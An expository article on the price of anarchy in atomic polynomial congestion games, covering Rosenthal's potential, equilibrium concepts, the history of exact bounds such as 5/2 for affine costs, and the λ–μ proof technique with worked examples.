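# The price of anarchy in polynomial congestion games, for Nash equilibria and their refinements

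## Congestion games, social cost and the price of anarchy

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources and incurs a cost for each, which depends only on how many players use that resource. Examples include drivers choosing routes through a road network and users choosing servers for their jobs. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. Because each player considers only their own cost, the total cost can be higher than under a central planner. The price of anarchy measures this inefficiency as the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

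### The model

A congestion game has n players and a finite set E of resources. Each player has a list of available actions, and an action is a subset of E. In a road network it would be the roads that make up one route from the player's origin to their destination. An outcome s consists of one action s_i for every player i. The load x_e(s) is the number of players whose action contains resource e. Every resource has a cost function c_e, and each player who uses e pays c_e(x_e(s)). Player i's cost is therefore

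C_i(s) = Σ c_e(x_e(s)), summed over the resources e in s_i.

The social cost C(s) is the sum of all players' costs. Since each of the x_e(s) users of a resource pays the same amount for it, one can also add up resource by resource:

C(s) = Σ x_e(s) · c_e(x_e(s)), summed over all e in E.

Using the average cost instead of the sum gives the same ratios, because the two differ only by a factor of n. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, studied both the sum and the maximum, which is the cost of the worst-off player, for costs of the form ax + b. They showed that the worst ratio is a constant for the sum but grows in proportion to the square root of the number of players for the maximum.

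A pure Nash equilibrium is an outcome s in which no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own action. In symbols, C_i(s) ≤ C_i(t) for every player i and every outcome t that differs from s only in i's action. "Pure" means that players do not randomise over their actions. The inequality is weak, so a player may keep their current action when another would give them the same cost, and many of the worst-case examples in this field depend on such ties.

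### Two roads and four drivers

This game is a small version of an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Four drivers travel from the same start to the same destination. A wide road takes 4 minutes regardless of traffic. A narrow road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If k drivers take the narrow road, the social cost is k² + 4(4 − k).

| Drivers on narrow road | Cost to each of them | Cost to each driver on wide road | Social cost | Potential (see below) | Equilibrium? |
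|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 16 | 16 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 13 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | – | 16 | 10 | yes |

The optimum sends two drivers down each road, at a social cost of 12. It is not an equilibrium, because either driver on the wide road can cut their trip from 4 minutes to 3 by switching to the narrow road. The switch adds one minute to the trip of each of the two drivers already there, so the total rises to 13. The last driver on the wide road now faces 4 minutes either way, so the outcome is an equilibrium whether they stay or switch. The total remains 13 if they stay but rises to 16 if they switch, because the other three drivers each lose another minute. The total would also be 16 if the narrow road did not exist.

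The equilibrium and the optimum differ even without the tie. If the wide road takes 4.5 minutes, all four drivers strictly prefer the narrow road, and the only equilibrium has a social cost of 16, compared with 13 at the optimum.

### Rosenthal's potential

Nothing so far guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists, and in many games (rock-paper-scissors, for one) none does. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, showed that every congestion game has at least one. The proof uses a single function of the outcome. For each resource, add up the costs at loads 1, 2 and so on up to the current load, and then sum over resources:

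Φ(s) = Σ ( c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(x_e(s)) ), summed over all e in E.

If the users of each resource arrive one at a time, and each incurs the resource's cost at the current load, counting themselves, then Φ is the sum of these costs.

Suppose now that player i switches from one action to another while everyone else stays put.

- On resources that belong to both actions, or to neither, the load does not change, and neither does the resource's part of Φ.
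- On a resource that the player leaves, the load falls from x to x − 1. The sum loses its last term, c_e(x), which is exactly what the player was paying there.
- On a resource that the player joins, the load rises from x to x + 1. The sum gains the term c_e(x + 1), which is exactly what the player now pays there.

In total, Φ changes by player i's new cost minus their old cost. A function with this property is called a potential. Since there are finitely many outcomes, some outcome minimises Φ. No player can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone at that outcome, because doing so would also lower Φ, so the outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium.

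The argument does not depend on whether costs rise or fall with load, so *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) states the existence result for arbitrary cost functions. The same argument shows that players who keep making improving switches, one at a time, must eventually stop at an equilibrium, because Φ falls at every step and no outcome can recur. However, the number of steps can be exponential in the number of players even when all costs are affine, that is, of the form ax + b (Roughgarden, *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, 2015).

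The potential Φ differs from the social cost, and *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) treats minimising each as a separate problem. In the table above, Φ is smallest with three or four drivers on the narrow road, while social cost is smallest with two. But when costs are polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients, social cost is at least Φ and at most (d + 1)Φ.

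### The price of anarchy of a game and of a class

For a single game, the price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. In the road example it is 16/12, or 4/3. The price of stability is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst, which is 13/12 in this example. *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) describes it as the "optimistic price of anarchy".

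Most theorems concern a class of games. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, define the price of anarchy of a class as the supremum of the ratio over all games in the class, which is the smallest number that no game's ratio exceeds. An upper bound therefore has to hold for every game, whereas a single game is enough to prove a lower bound. The road example proves only that the price of anarchy for affine costs is at least 4/3.

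No single game need attain the supremum. For affine games the value is 5/2, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias give a game with three players that reaches it. They also consider symmetric games, in which all players have the same available actions. There the largest ratio with n players is exactly

(5n − 2)/(2n + 1) = 5/2 − 9/(4n + 2).

This ratio is 13/7 for three players, 2 for four, and about 2.48 for a hundred. The price of anarchy of symmetric affine games is thus also 5/2, though no game in the class reaches it. Correa, de Jong and colleagues later proved in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* that the same formula is exact when players choose routes through a network with a common origin and destination. That question had been open for more than a decade.

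A price of anarchy of 5/2 may be the ratio of an actual game, or a limit that ever larger games approach but never reach. Either way, it does not estimate the ratio for a particular network. The four drivers above play a symmetric affine game with a ratio of 4/3, well below the ratio of 2 that is possible in such games with four players.

### Polynomial costs and the sign of the coefficients

A polynomial congestion game of degree d is a congestion game in which every cost function has the form

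c_e(x) = a_0 + a_1·x + … + a_d·x^d, with every coefficient at least zero.

The coefficients may differ between resources. Degree 1 is the affine case, which covers both roads in the example, since the wide road has cost 4 and the narrow road has cost x.

The theory depends on the coefficients being nonnegative, which ensures that doubling the load on a resource multiplies its cost by at most 2^d. Without this condition there is no such limit, even if every cost that can occur is positive. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, give the example of a shared machine that needs one second for the first task and two for each later one, because it has to reset in between. Its cost is 2x − 1, which is positive and increasing at every load from 1 upwards, but the class excludes it because the constant term is negative.

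The bound fails if all affine costs of this kind are allowed. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with two players, two actions each (A and B) and four resources. If both players choose the same action, each has cost w + 1. If the first chooses A and the second B, each has cost w. If the first chooses B and the second A, each has cost 1. Both of these last two outcomes are equilibria when w is greater than 1, since a player who switches alone ends up with cost w + 1. The ratio of their costs is w, which can be arbitrarily large.

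They take this as evidence that the ratio measures something the players do not respond to, and they have a point. If both roads in the example above take ten minutes longer, no driver has a reason to act differently. The equilibria are the same, but the ratio falls from 16/12 to 56/52, or about 1.08. The ratio is meaningful only if costs are measured from a true zero, as travel times are but the numbers in an arbitrary payoff table may not be. Before applying a bound to a cost curve fitted to data, one therefore has to check the curve for negative coefficients.

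### Atomic and nonatomic games

The games defined above are atomic, meaning that there are finitely many players and each adds a full unit to the load of every resource they use. In a nonatomic game, the players form a continuum and each has a negligible effect on the load. At equilibrium, all traffic takes a lowest-cost route available to it, a condition named after the transport researcher John Wardrop. Correa and colleagues describe this equilibrium as the limiting case of a Nash equilibrium with infinitely many players, each responsible for an infinitesimal share of the flow.

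The road example shows how the limit works. Suppose there are n drivers, with n even, and the wide road takes n minutes. The equilibria put either n or n − 1 drivers on the narrow road, while the optimum puts half of them there. The worst equilibrium has a social cost 4/3 times the optimum for every such n. For the best equilibrium, the ratio is 13/12 when n is 4 and 1.32 when n is 100, and it tends to 4/3 as n grows. In the continuum, the only equilibrium has everybody on the narrow road. This is consistent with the general result, noted by Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026) in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, that the price of anarchy and the price of stability coincide in nonatomic games. The largest ratio any nonatomic game with affine costs can have is also 4/3, well below the 5/2 for atomic games, so bounds for the two models are not interchangeable.

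Another variant gives players different weights, so a lorry adds more to the load than a car. Rosenthal's argument does not extend to all weighted games, and some have no pure equilibrium. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) recounts that a potential still exists when costs are affine. From here on, "congestion game" means an atomic game with unweighted players unless stated otherwise.

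### Mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Researchers prove bounds for four nested sets of outcomes, the smallest of which is the set of pure equilibria. The other three allow randomization, so they use expected costs.

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player picks an action at random, independently of the others, and no player can lower their expected cost by changing their own probabilities. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player which action to take. No player who has heard their recommendation can gain by disobeying it. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Coarse correlated equilibria also describe the long-run play of people who learn from experience, provided that none of them would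 have done better on average by sticking to a single action throughout.

Roughgarden uses one game to show that all four equilibrium concepts differ. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and the cost of a resource is the number of players who choose it.

- In a pure equilibrium the players are on four different resources and each pays 1.
- If everyone chooses uniformly at random, the result is a mixed equilibrium. Each player expects to share with half a person (three others, each there with probability 1/6) and pays 3/2.
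- For a correlated equilibrium that is not mixed, take all outcomes in which two players share one resource and the other two have one each, and draw one of these uniformly. Each player again expects to pay 3/2, and any other resource would cost them 3/2 as well.
- Now restrict the draw to those outcomes in which the three occupied resources are 0, 2 and 4, or else 1, 3 and 5. A player who commits in advance to any one resource still expects 3/2, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated one: a player who hears "2" knows that resource 3 is empty and can move there and pay 1.

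Each player's cost is 1 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy of this game is 1 for pure equilibria and at least 3/2 for each of the larger sets. Enlarging the set of outcomes cannot lower the worst ratio. Refinements, such as the perfect and proper equilibria that allow for small mistakes, keep only some of the Nash equilibria, so they cannot raise the ratio.

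## Why congestion games became the standard test case

### From two roads to general congestion games

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou used an example of two roads to show that drivers who each choose well for themselves can do badly as a group. The example gives no limit on the size of the loss. John Nash later proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, and in 1973 Rosenthal proved that congestion games have one even if players do not randomise.

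A quarter of a century later, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed the price of anarchy as a measure for systems, such as the Internet, that no authority regulates. Several early papers call it the coordination ratio, but the abstract of the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) uses "price of anarchy".

Their model has m parallel links, and each user sends a given amount of traffic over one of them. The social cost is the load on the busiest link. With two identical links the worst ratio is 3/2, which two users with one unit of traffic each can reach. If each user chooses a link by tossing a coin, neither can gain by changing their probabilities, because the other is equally likely to be on either link. The busiest link then carries two units half of the time and one unit otherwise, so its expected load is 3/2, while the optimum is 1.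 With m identical links the worst ratio grows like log m / log log m. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002), in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, proved that it grows like log m / log log log m when links may have different speeds, which settled a question left open in 1999.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos studied arbitrary networks in 2000. They measured total travel time instead of the load on the busiest link, and modelled traffic as a continuum instead of a finite set of users. For affine cost functions, the worst ratio in any network is 4/3, which Pigou's two roads already attain. They also showed that, for all continuous nondecreasing cost functions, the total travel time of selfish traffic is at most that of twice as much traffic routed optimally.

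The case of finitely many players in general networks remained. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias saw congestion games as a "unifying thread" between the two earlier models. In the parallel-links model, every action is a single resource, though players have weights. In selfish routing, there are infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect. At the same conference in 2005, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias and, independently, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005) proved that the price of anarchy for affine costs is 5/2. *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, the paper by Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, also covers weighted players, for whom the price of anarchy is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618.

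Both papers also bounded the ratio for polynomial costs of degree d, but less precisely. Awerbuch and colleagues placed it between d^(d/2) and 2^d · d^(d+1), up to constant factors. For degree 10, those expressions equal 10^5 and about 10^14. Even the lower bound rules out a finite-player version of the result about doubled traffic. Sending c times as much traffic along the optimal routes multiplies the optimal cost by at most c^(d+1), and for any fixed c, d^(d/2) exceeds that once d is large enough.

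In *Exact Price of Anarchy for Polynomial Congestion Games* (journal version 2011), Sebastian Aland and four co-authors gave the exact price of anarchy for every degree: 5/2 for degree 1, 115/12 (about 9.6) for degree 2 and 1163/28 (about 41.5) for degree 3. In *Weighted Congestion Games* (2010), Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden characterised the price of anarchy for weighted players in terms of the allowed cost functions.

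### Guaranteed equilibria and the link to potential games

The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is defined only for games that have a pure equilibrium. Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that every congestion game has one, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias give this as the reason why the ratio is natural to study in these games. The guarantee is convenient but not strictly necessary. Roughgarden points out that the usual proofs also work for weighted congestion games, some of which have no pure equilibrium, because the same bounds cover mixed and correlated equilibria, which always exist.

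The potential also connects congestion games to potential games, which economists had reason to study in their own right. In *Potential Games* (1996), Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the converse of Rosenthal's result: every finite game with a potential can be written as a congestion game with the same players, actions and costs.

By the definition of a potential P, the difference between player i's cost C_i and P does not depend on i's own action. A standard proof starts from this fact, written as

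C_i(s) = P(s) + D_i(s_−i),

where s_−i stands for the actions of everyone except i. The proof then builds one set of resources for each term.

- For every outcome t, add a resource that each player i uses whenever they choose the action t_i. All n players use it together only in outcome t. Its cost is P(t) at load n and zero at any lower load.
- For every player i and every combination of actions by the others, add a resource that i always uses. Any other player uses it only when departing from that combination, so i is alone on it exactly when the others play the combination. Its cost is the matching value of D_i at load 1 and zero at any higher load.

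With two players and two actions, A and B, the first step gives the four resources AA, AB, BA and BB. If player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, player 1 uses AA and AB, and player 2 uses AB and BB. They share only AB, so each player's cost is P(AB), as required.

The construction is large, since ten players with two actions each need 1,024 resources of the first kind and 5,120 of the second. Its costs are also very different from the polynomials in the theorems above. One kind of resource is free unless all the players use it, and the cost of the other can fall as more players use it. The value 5/2 therefore does not apply to all potential games, although any theorem about congestion games with arbitrary costs does.

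*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a potential game in which the ratio of the optimum to the worst equilibrium is infinite. Two players each choose between two actions and always receive the same payoff, which therefore serves as a potential. The payoff is positive if both choose their first action and zero otherwise. If both choose their second action, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium with a total payoff of zero.

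### Bounds that do not grow with the game

For affine costs, the worst ratio is 2 with two players and 5/2 with three or more, and it does not increase with the number of resources. Awerbuch and colleagues contrast this with parallel links, where the ratio grows as links are added. An engineer who knows only that delays are affine can apply the 5/2 bound to a network of unknown size. The bound holds for the sum of costs but not for the cost of the worst-off player.

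The bound can be independent of size because the social cost is a sum over resources. Take a resource with cost x that has z users at an equilibrium and y users at the optimum. If one of those y players switched to their optimal action alone, they would find at most z + 1 users on the resource, counting themselves. Together the y players would pay at most y(z + 1) for it. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias compare this with what the resource contributes to the social cost in the two outcomes, y² and z²:

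y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)·y² + (1/3)·z², for all integers y, z ≥ 0.

Summing this inequality over the resources leads to a bound of 5/2 on the price of anarchy. The inequality does not involve the graph, the paths or the number of players, so a question about all games of a certain kind reduces to one about pairs of integers.

The restriction to integers matters because the inequality can fail for other values. When y = 1, the two sides are equal at z = 1 and z = 2, but the inequality fails between these points. At z = 1.5, for example, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 2.42. Loads in a weighted game can take such values, which is consistent with the higher ratio of 2.618 for weighted games.

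### Exact values as a baseline

Two upper bounds cannot show which of two equilibrium concepts is worse, because either bound may be loose. Mixed equilibria with affine costs are a case in point. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias first proved a bound of about 2.618 for them, compared with 2.5 for pure equilibria. The gap could have meant that randomising makes the worst case worse, or only that the proof was imprecise. They soon found that the value is 2.5 even for correlated equilibria, a larger set, so the gap came from the proof. Roughgarden later extended the result to any given set of nonnegative, nondecreasing cost functions: the worst ratio over the whole class is the same for pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. (The individual game with six resources described above, where they differ, is no exception, because the theorem concerns the supremum over all games.)

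The same baseline is useful when players are only roughly rational. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, measured how much the price of anarchy rises and the price of stability falls when players ignore gains below a threshold. Their bounds for the price of anarchy are tight, so the increase comes from the players' tolerance and not from loose bounds.

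The price of anarchy in congestion games can also be compared with what efficient algorithms can guarantee. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias place it beside two older ratios in computer science. The competitive ratio measures the loss from not knowing the future, and the approximation ratio measures the loss from limited computing power. In a congestion game, the price of anarchy and the approximation ratio have the same denominator, the minimum social cost, and researchers also study how to find that minimum for its own sake. Dario Paccagnan and Martin Gairing proved that for affine costs no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2, unless P = NP. A central planner with realistic computing power therefore cannot always attain the optimum, and its worst-case guarantee is at best 2, compared with 5/2 for selfish players.

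### The class in use

Anagnostides and colleagues studied whether counting only perfect or proper equilibria, rather than all Nash equilibria, lowers the price of anarchy. For lower bounds, they used polynomial congestion games as a "proof of concept", calling congestion games "perhaps the most well-studied class of games" for the price of anarchy.

Congestion games are a natural choice because their potential ensures that pure equilibria of both kinds exist and that local search can find them. Paccagnan and Gairing had already shown how hard the minimum social cost is to approximate, and this hardness yields a lower bound on the price of anarchy for the refined equilibria. The exact values for Nash equilibria are also known, so the bound can be compared with them. For affine costs, the lower bound is 2, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, against 5/2 for all Nash equilibria.

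The same paper also tests algorithms on congestion games. When all players travel between the same two points of a network, solving a minimum-cost flow problem gives a perfect equilibrium in polynomial time. Critics of worst-case analysis use these games too. Piliouras and colleagues take their examples of unstable equilibria from the congestion games that prove existing bounds tight.

### Utility games and auctions

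The price of anarchy is also well understood for other games, including some in which players maximise payoffs. Roughgarden treats two such classes alongside affine congestion games. In both, the ratio is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible value, so it is at most 1 and lower values are worse.

In a valid utility game, each player chooses a subset of a ground set, such as the locations where a firm opens its shops. The social value depends only on the union of these subsets, and adding an element to a larger set increases the value by no more than adding it to a smaller one. Each player receives at least what their choice adds to the social value, and the players together receive no more than the social value. If the social value never falls when the set grows, the worst ratio of equilibrium to optimal social value is exactly 1/2.

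Two firms and two equally valuable towns are enough to reach it. The first firm can open in either town, while the second can open only in the northern town or stay out. Each firm's payoff is the value it adds. If the first firm opens in the north and the second stays out, neither gains by switching alone, and the southern town has no shop. At the optimum, the first firm opens in the south and the second in the north, so both towns are served.

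These auctions sell several goods at once. Each good goes to its highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. For any set of goods, a bidder's bids may not add up to more than the set is worth to them. The social value includes the seller's revenue, so it can exceed the sum of the bidders' payoffs.

Both classes resemble economic life at least as closely as road networks do, but they have drawbacks as test cases. A valid utility game may have no pure equilibrium, so a refinement that keeps only some of the pure equilibria may have none to choose from. The bound of 1/2 is also a single number for a very broad class, whereas polynomial congestion games have a separate exact value for each degree. Congestion games can therefore reveal whether a new equilibrium concept matches the Nash value at one degree but falls below it at another.

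### Is the class too special?

Researchers may have settled on congestion games because they are tractable, but tractable games need not be typical. Congestion games are potential games, which are rare. Suppose that in a game with two players and two actions each, the players switch actions in turn until they have passed through all four outcomes and returned to the first. If the game has a potential, the changes in the switching player's cost must add up to zero, because the potential returns to its starting value. Costs drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability zero. Requiring polynomial costs with nonnegative coefficients narrows the class further.

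Shared resources are a less restrictive model than they appear. According to *Representation of finite games as network congestion games*, every finite game is a congestion game on some network if players may have different weights. The same holds if they have equal weights but different cost functions. The class shrinks to the potential games only when players have the same weights and the same cost functions. Much of the theory also holds for players with different weights, as the value 2.618 and the general characterisation by Bhawalkar and colleagues show.

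The reply supports using congestion games to describe strategic situations, but it does not extend the numerical bounds to all of them. The price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large in finite games, but it is bounded in weighted congestion games with polynomial costs of a fixed degree. Finite games that exceed this bound can therefore be written as congestion games only with other cost functions, to which the bound does not apply.

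An upper bound for polynomial congestion games covers only games with such costs, and it fails for the two-action coordination game above. But a lower bound also holds for every larger class, because the larger class still contains the games that establish the bound. The lower bounds that Anagnostides and colleagues prove for perfect and proper equilibria in polynomial congestion games therefore hold for potential games in general.

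## Proving that no equilibrium exceeds a given ratio

An upper bound must hold for every equilibrium of every game in the class, regardless of the game's network or number of players. The standard proof establishes such a bound by comparing an arbitrary equilibrium with an optimal outcome one resource at a time.

### The proof in four steps

Let s be a pure Nash equilibrium and s* an optimal outcome of the same game. Let x_e and y_e be the loads of resource e in s and s*, respectively. Let (s*_i, s_−i) be the outcome in which player i plays their action in s* and every other player plays their action in s.

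1. **Use the equilibrium condition once per player.** No player gains by switching alone, and switching to the optimal action is one of the options, so C_i(s) ≤ C_i(s*_i, s_−i).
2. **Add up over the players.** This gives C(s) ≤ Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i). The right-hand side is the sum of n separate hypothetical switches and not the cost of any single outcome.
3. **Regroup by resource.** Resource e belongs to the optimal actions of exactly y_e players. Each of them would find at most x_e + 1 users there, counting themselves. If costs do not fall with load, the sum is therefore at most Σ y_e · c_e(x_e + 1), taken over all resources.
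4. **Bound each term.** Find two constants λ and μ, with μ < 1, such that

y · c(x + 1) ≤ λ · y · c(y) + μ · x · c(x)

for every cost function c in the class and all integers x, y ≥ 0. Adding this up over the resources gives C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s), and so C(s)/C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

Only the last step depends on the cost functions, and it concerns a single resource with two loads. The hard part is choosing λ and μ well.

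The second step adds together the costs of different players, which assumes that their costs are comparable. Multiplying all of one player's costs by ten leaves that player's preferences and the equilibria unchanged, but it changes C(s) and C(s*). Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, point out that almost all analyses of the price of anarchy assume that such comparisons between players make sense. They replace the sum with a weighted product of the players' utilities and prove bounds that do not depend on each player's units. For travel times, the sum is a natural choice if a minute matters equally to everyone.

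### Affine costs

For c(x) = x, the constants λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work. The inequality is the one that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used, with x now standing for the equilibrium load:

y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)·y² + (1/3)·x², for all integers x, y ≥ 0.

To prove it, multiply by 3 and move everything to one side. The claim becomes x² − 3xy + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0.

- If y = 0, the left side is x².
- If y = 1, it is x² − 3x + 2 = (x − 1)(x − 2). This is negative only strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no integers.
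- If y ≥ 2, the left side is smallest at x = 3y/2, where it equals y(11y/4 − 3). That is positive.

Apart from the trivial case x = y = 0, equality holds only when y = 1 and x is 1 or 2.

The inequality extends to a general affine cost ax + b. Multiplying it by a and adding b·y ≤ (5/3)·b·y + (1/3)·b·x, which holds because b is not negative, gives the inequality of step 4 for ax + b. The price of anarchy for affine costs is therefore at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

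Both a and b must be nonnegative here, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For example, the inequality fails for the machine that resets between tasks, whose cost is 2x − 1. At x = y = 1, the left side is c(2) = 3 and the right side is 5/3 + 1/3 = 2.

The first example, with four drivers, shows how loose the proof can be. The equilibrium in which all four use the narrow road has a social cost of 16, while the optimum, with two drivers on each road, has a social cost of 12.

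| Stage of the proof | Value |
|---|---|
| Social cost of the equilibrium | 16 |
| Sum of the four hypothetical switches (step 2) | 16 |
| Sum regrouped by resource (step 3) | 18 |
| (5/3) · 12 + (1/3) · 16 (step 4) | 25.3 |

The first two steps lose nothing, because every driver is indifferent. Step 3 loses 2 minutes, because two drivers use the narrow road in both outcomes and the proof counts their delay as if the road had five users instead of four. Step 4 loses more than 7 minutes, because the inequality is strict at both roads' load pairs. A game reaches 5/2 only if no step loses anything. In particular, every player must be indifferent between their equilibrium action and their optimal one, a property that Hill and colleagues prove for worst-case games even when resources carry tolls.

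The first step can also do more work. In a symmetric game every player could switch to any player's optimal action, so there are n inequalities per player instead of one. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias average them. For costs c(x) = x this yields

C(s) ≤ Σ [ ((n − 1)/n) · y_e(x_e + 1) + (1/n) · y_e ].

Applying the same integer inequality to the first part and y ≤ y² to the second gives λ = (5n − 2)/(3n) and μ = (n − 1)/(3n). Then λ/(1 − μ) is (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), the exact price of anarchy for symmetric games with n players.

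### Where 5/3 and 1/3 come from

Each pair of loads imposes one linear condition on λ and μ. For c(x) = x and y = 1, the loads x = 1 and x = 2 require

λ + μ ≥ 2 and λ + 4μ ≥ 3.

Averaging these two conditions gives λ + (5/2)μ ≥ 5/2, which rearranges to λ/(1 − μ) ≥ 5/2, so no choice of constants gives a bound below 5/2 by this method. Constants that achieve 5/2 must satisfy both conditions with equality, and the only such pair is λ = 5/3, μ = 1/3.

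Roughgarden describes the search geometrically. Each condition rules out part of the (λ, μ) plane, and the best bound usually lies at a corner where two boundary lines cross. The ratio λ/(1 − μ) rises with μ along the line λ + μ = 2 and falls along λ + 4μ = 3, so the best point is their intersection. In practice, one guesses which two load pairs determine the bound, solves their two equations for λ and μ, and then checks the inequality for all other loads.

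### Quadratic costs

Now let costs be polynomials of degree 2. For c(x) = x² the condition is y(x + 1)² ≤ λy³ + μx³. The two load pairs that matter are y = 1 with x = 2 and y = 1 with x = 3:

9 = λ + 8μ and 16 = λ + 27μ.

Subtracting gives μ = 7/19, and then λ = 115/19. The bound is

(115/19)/(12/19) = 115/12, or about 9.583.

It remains to check all other loads. Multiplied by 19, the claim is 115y³ + 7x³ − 19y(x + 1)² ≥ 0.

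- If y = 0, the left side is 7x³.
- If y = 1, it factorises as (x − 2)(x − 3)(7x + 16), which is never negative at an integer x ≥ 0.
- If y ≥ 2, divide by y³ and set t = x/y. Since 1/y is at most 1/2, the result is at least 115 + 7t³ − 19(t + 1/2)². The minimum of that expression over t ≥ 0 is about 51, at t ≈ 2.22.

A quadratic cost may also contain a linear term and a constant term. Both constants in the quadratic inequality are larger than in the affine case (115/19 exceeds 5/3, and 7/19 exceeds 1/3), so the affine inequality implies the bound needed for these terms. Adding the three inequalities, weighted by the cost's nonnegative coefficients, completes the proof.

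As before, a weighted average of the two conditions shows that no other constants give a better bound. Weights of 11/12 on the condition for x = 2 and 1/12 on the one for x = 3 give λ + (115/12)μ ≥ 115/12. The weights also suggest that in a worst-case game, resources at load 2 must count eleven times as much as resources at load 3.

Getting the best bound requires optimizing λ and μ together. When Christodoulou and Koutsoupias first extended their affine proof to polynomials, they fixed μ at 1/2 and looked for a suitable λ. For integer loads and quadratic costs, the smallest λ that then works is 5, which gives a bound of 10. For affine costs, fixing μ at 1/2 gives a bound of 3 instead of 5/2.

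### The formula for every degree

For c(x) = x^d and y = 1, a load of x requires (x + 1)^d ≤ λ + μ·x^(d+1). The left side is what one player would pay after moving to a resource that already has x users. The power x^(d+1) is what the resource contributes to the social cost at equilibrium. The two are equal when

(x + 1)^d = x^(d+1).

This equation has one positive root, usually written Φ_d. Along the boundary line for a load below Φ_d the ratio λ/(1 − μ) rises with μ, and for a load above Φ_d it falls. The crossing that matters is therefore between the two integers on either side of the root. Let k be the integer part of Φ_d. Solving the two equations for loads k and k + 1 gives

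μ = ((k + 2)^d − (k + 1)^d) / ((k + 1)^(d+1) − k^(d+1)) and λ = (k + 1)^d − μ·k^(d+1).

Substituting these into λ/(1 − μ) produces the formula of Aland and co-authors for the exact price of anarchy, which Olver later obtained independently:

[ (k + 1)^(2d+1) − k^(d+1)·(k + 2)^d ] / [ (k + 1)^(d+1) − (k + 2)^d + (k + 1)^d − k^(d+1) ].

For d = 1 the root is the golden ratio, about 1.618, so k = 1 and the formula gives (8 − 3)/(4 − 3 + 2 − 1) = 5/2.

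| Degree d | Root Φ_d | Loads that matter | λ | μ | Price of anarchy | Decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.618 | 1 and 2 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 5/2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.148 | 2 and 3 | 6.053 | 0.368 | 115/12 | 9.583 |
| 3 | 2.630 | 2 and 3 | 17.89 | 0.569 | 1163/28 | 41.54 |
| 4 | 3.080 | 3 and 4 | 141.2 | 0.472 | 110269/412 | 267.6 |
| 5 | 3.506 | 3 and 4 | 569.1 | 0.624 | 1916179/1266 | 1,514 |

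The decimals agree with those for games without tolls in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019), which also gives 12,345.20 for degree 6.

Taking logarithms of the equation for the root gives d · ln(1 + 1/x) = ln x. When d is large, x is also large and ln(1 + 1/x) is close to 1/x. So x · ln x is close to d, and Φ_d grows like d/ln d. The price of anarchy lies between k^(d+1) and Φ_d^(d+1), so it grows roughly like (d/ln d)^(d+1). The upper bound is the exact value for weighted players.

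This growth rate approximates the formula poorly at any particular degree, because the exponent magnifies small errors in the base. At degree 10 it gives about 1.0 × 10^7, while the exact value is about 8.9 × 10^7. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2018) describes Φ_d more precisely with the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·e^w. The paper's summary of earlier results lists k^(d+1) as the price of anarchy for unweighted players, but that expression is only a lower estimate, equal to 1 for affine costs and 8 for quadratic costs.

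When no formula is available, a computer can find the constants. Set ν = 1/λ and ρ = (1 − μ)/λ. The condition of step 4 becomes

ν · y · c(x + 1) ≤ y · c(y) + (ν − ρ) · x · c(x),

which is linear in ν and ρ, and the bound on the price of anarchy is 1/ρ. Maximising ρ is therefore a linear program with one constraint for each cost function and each pair of loads up to the number of players. If all costs are nonnegative combinations of a few basis functions, such as 1, x and x², it is enough to include the basis functions. Paccagnan and colleagues use linear programs of this kind to design tolls and to compute the price of anarchy that results.

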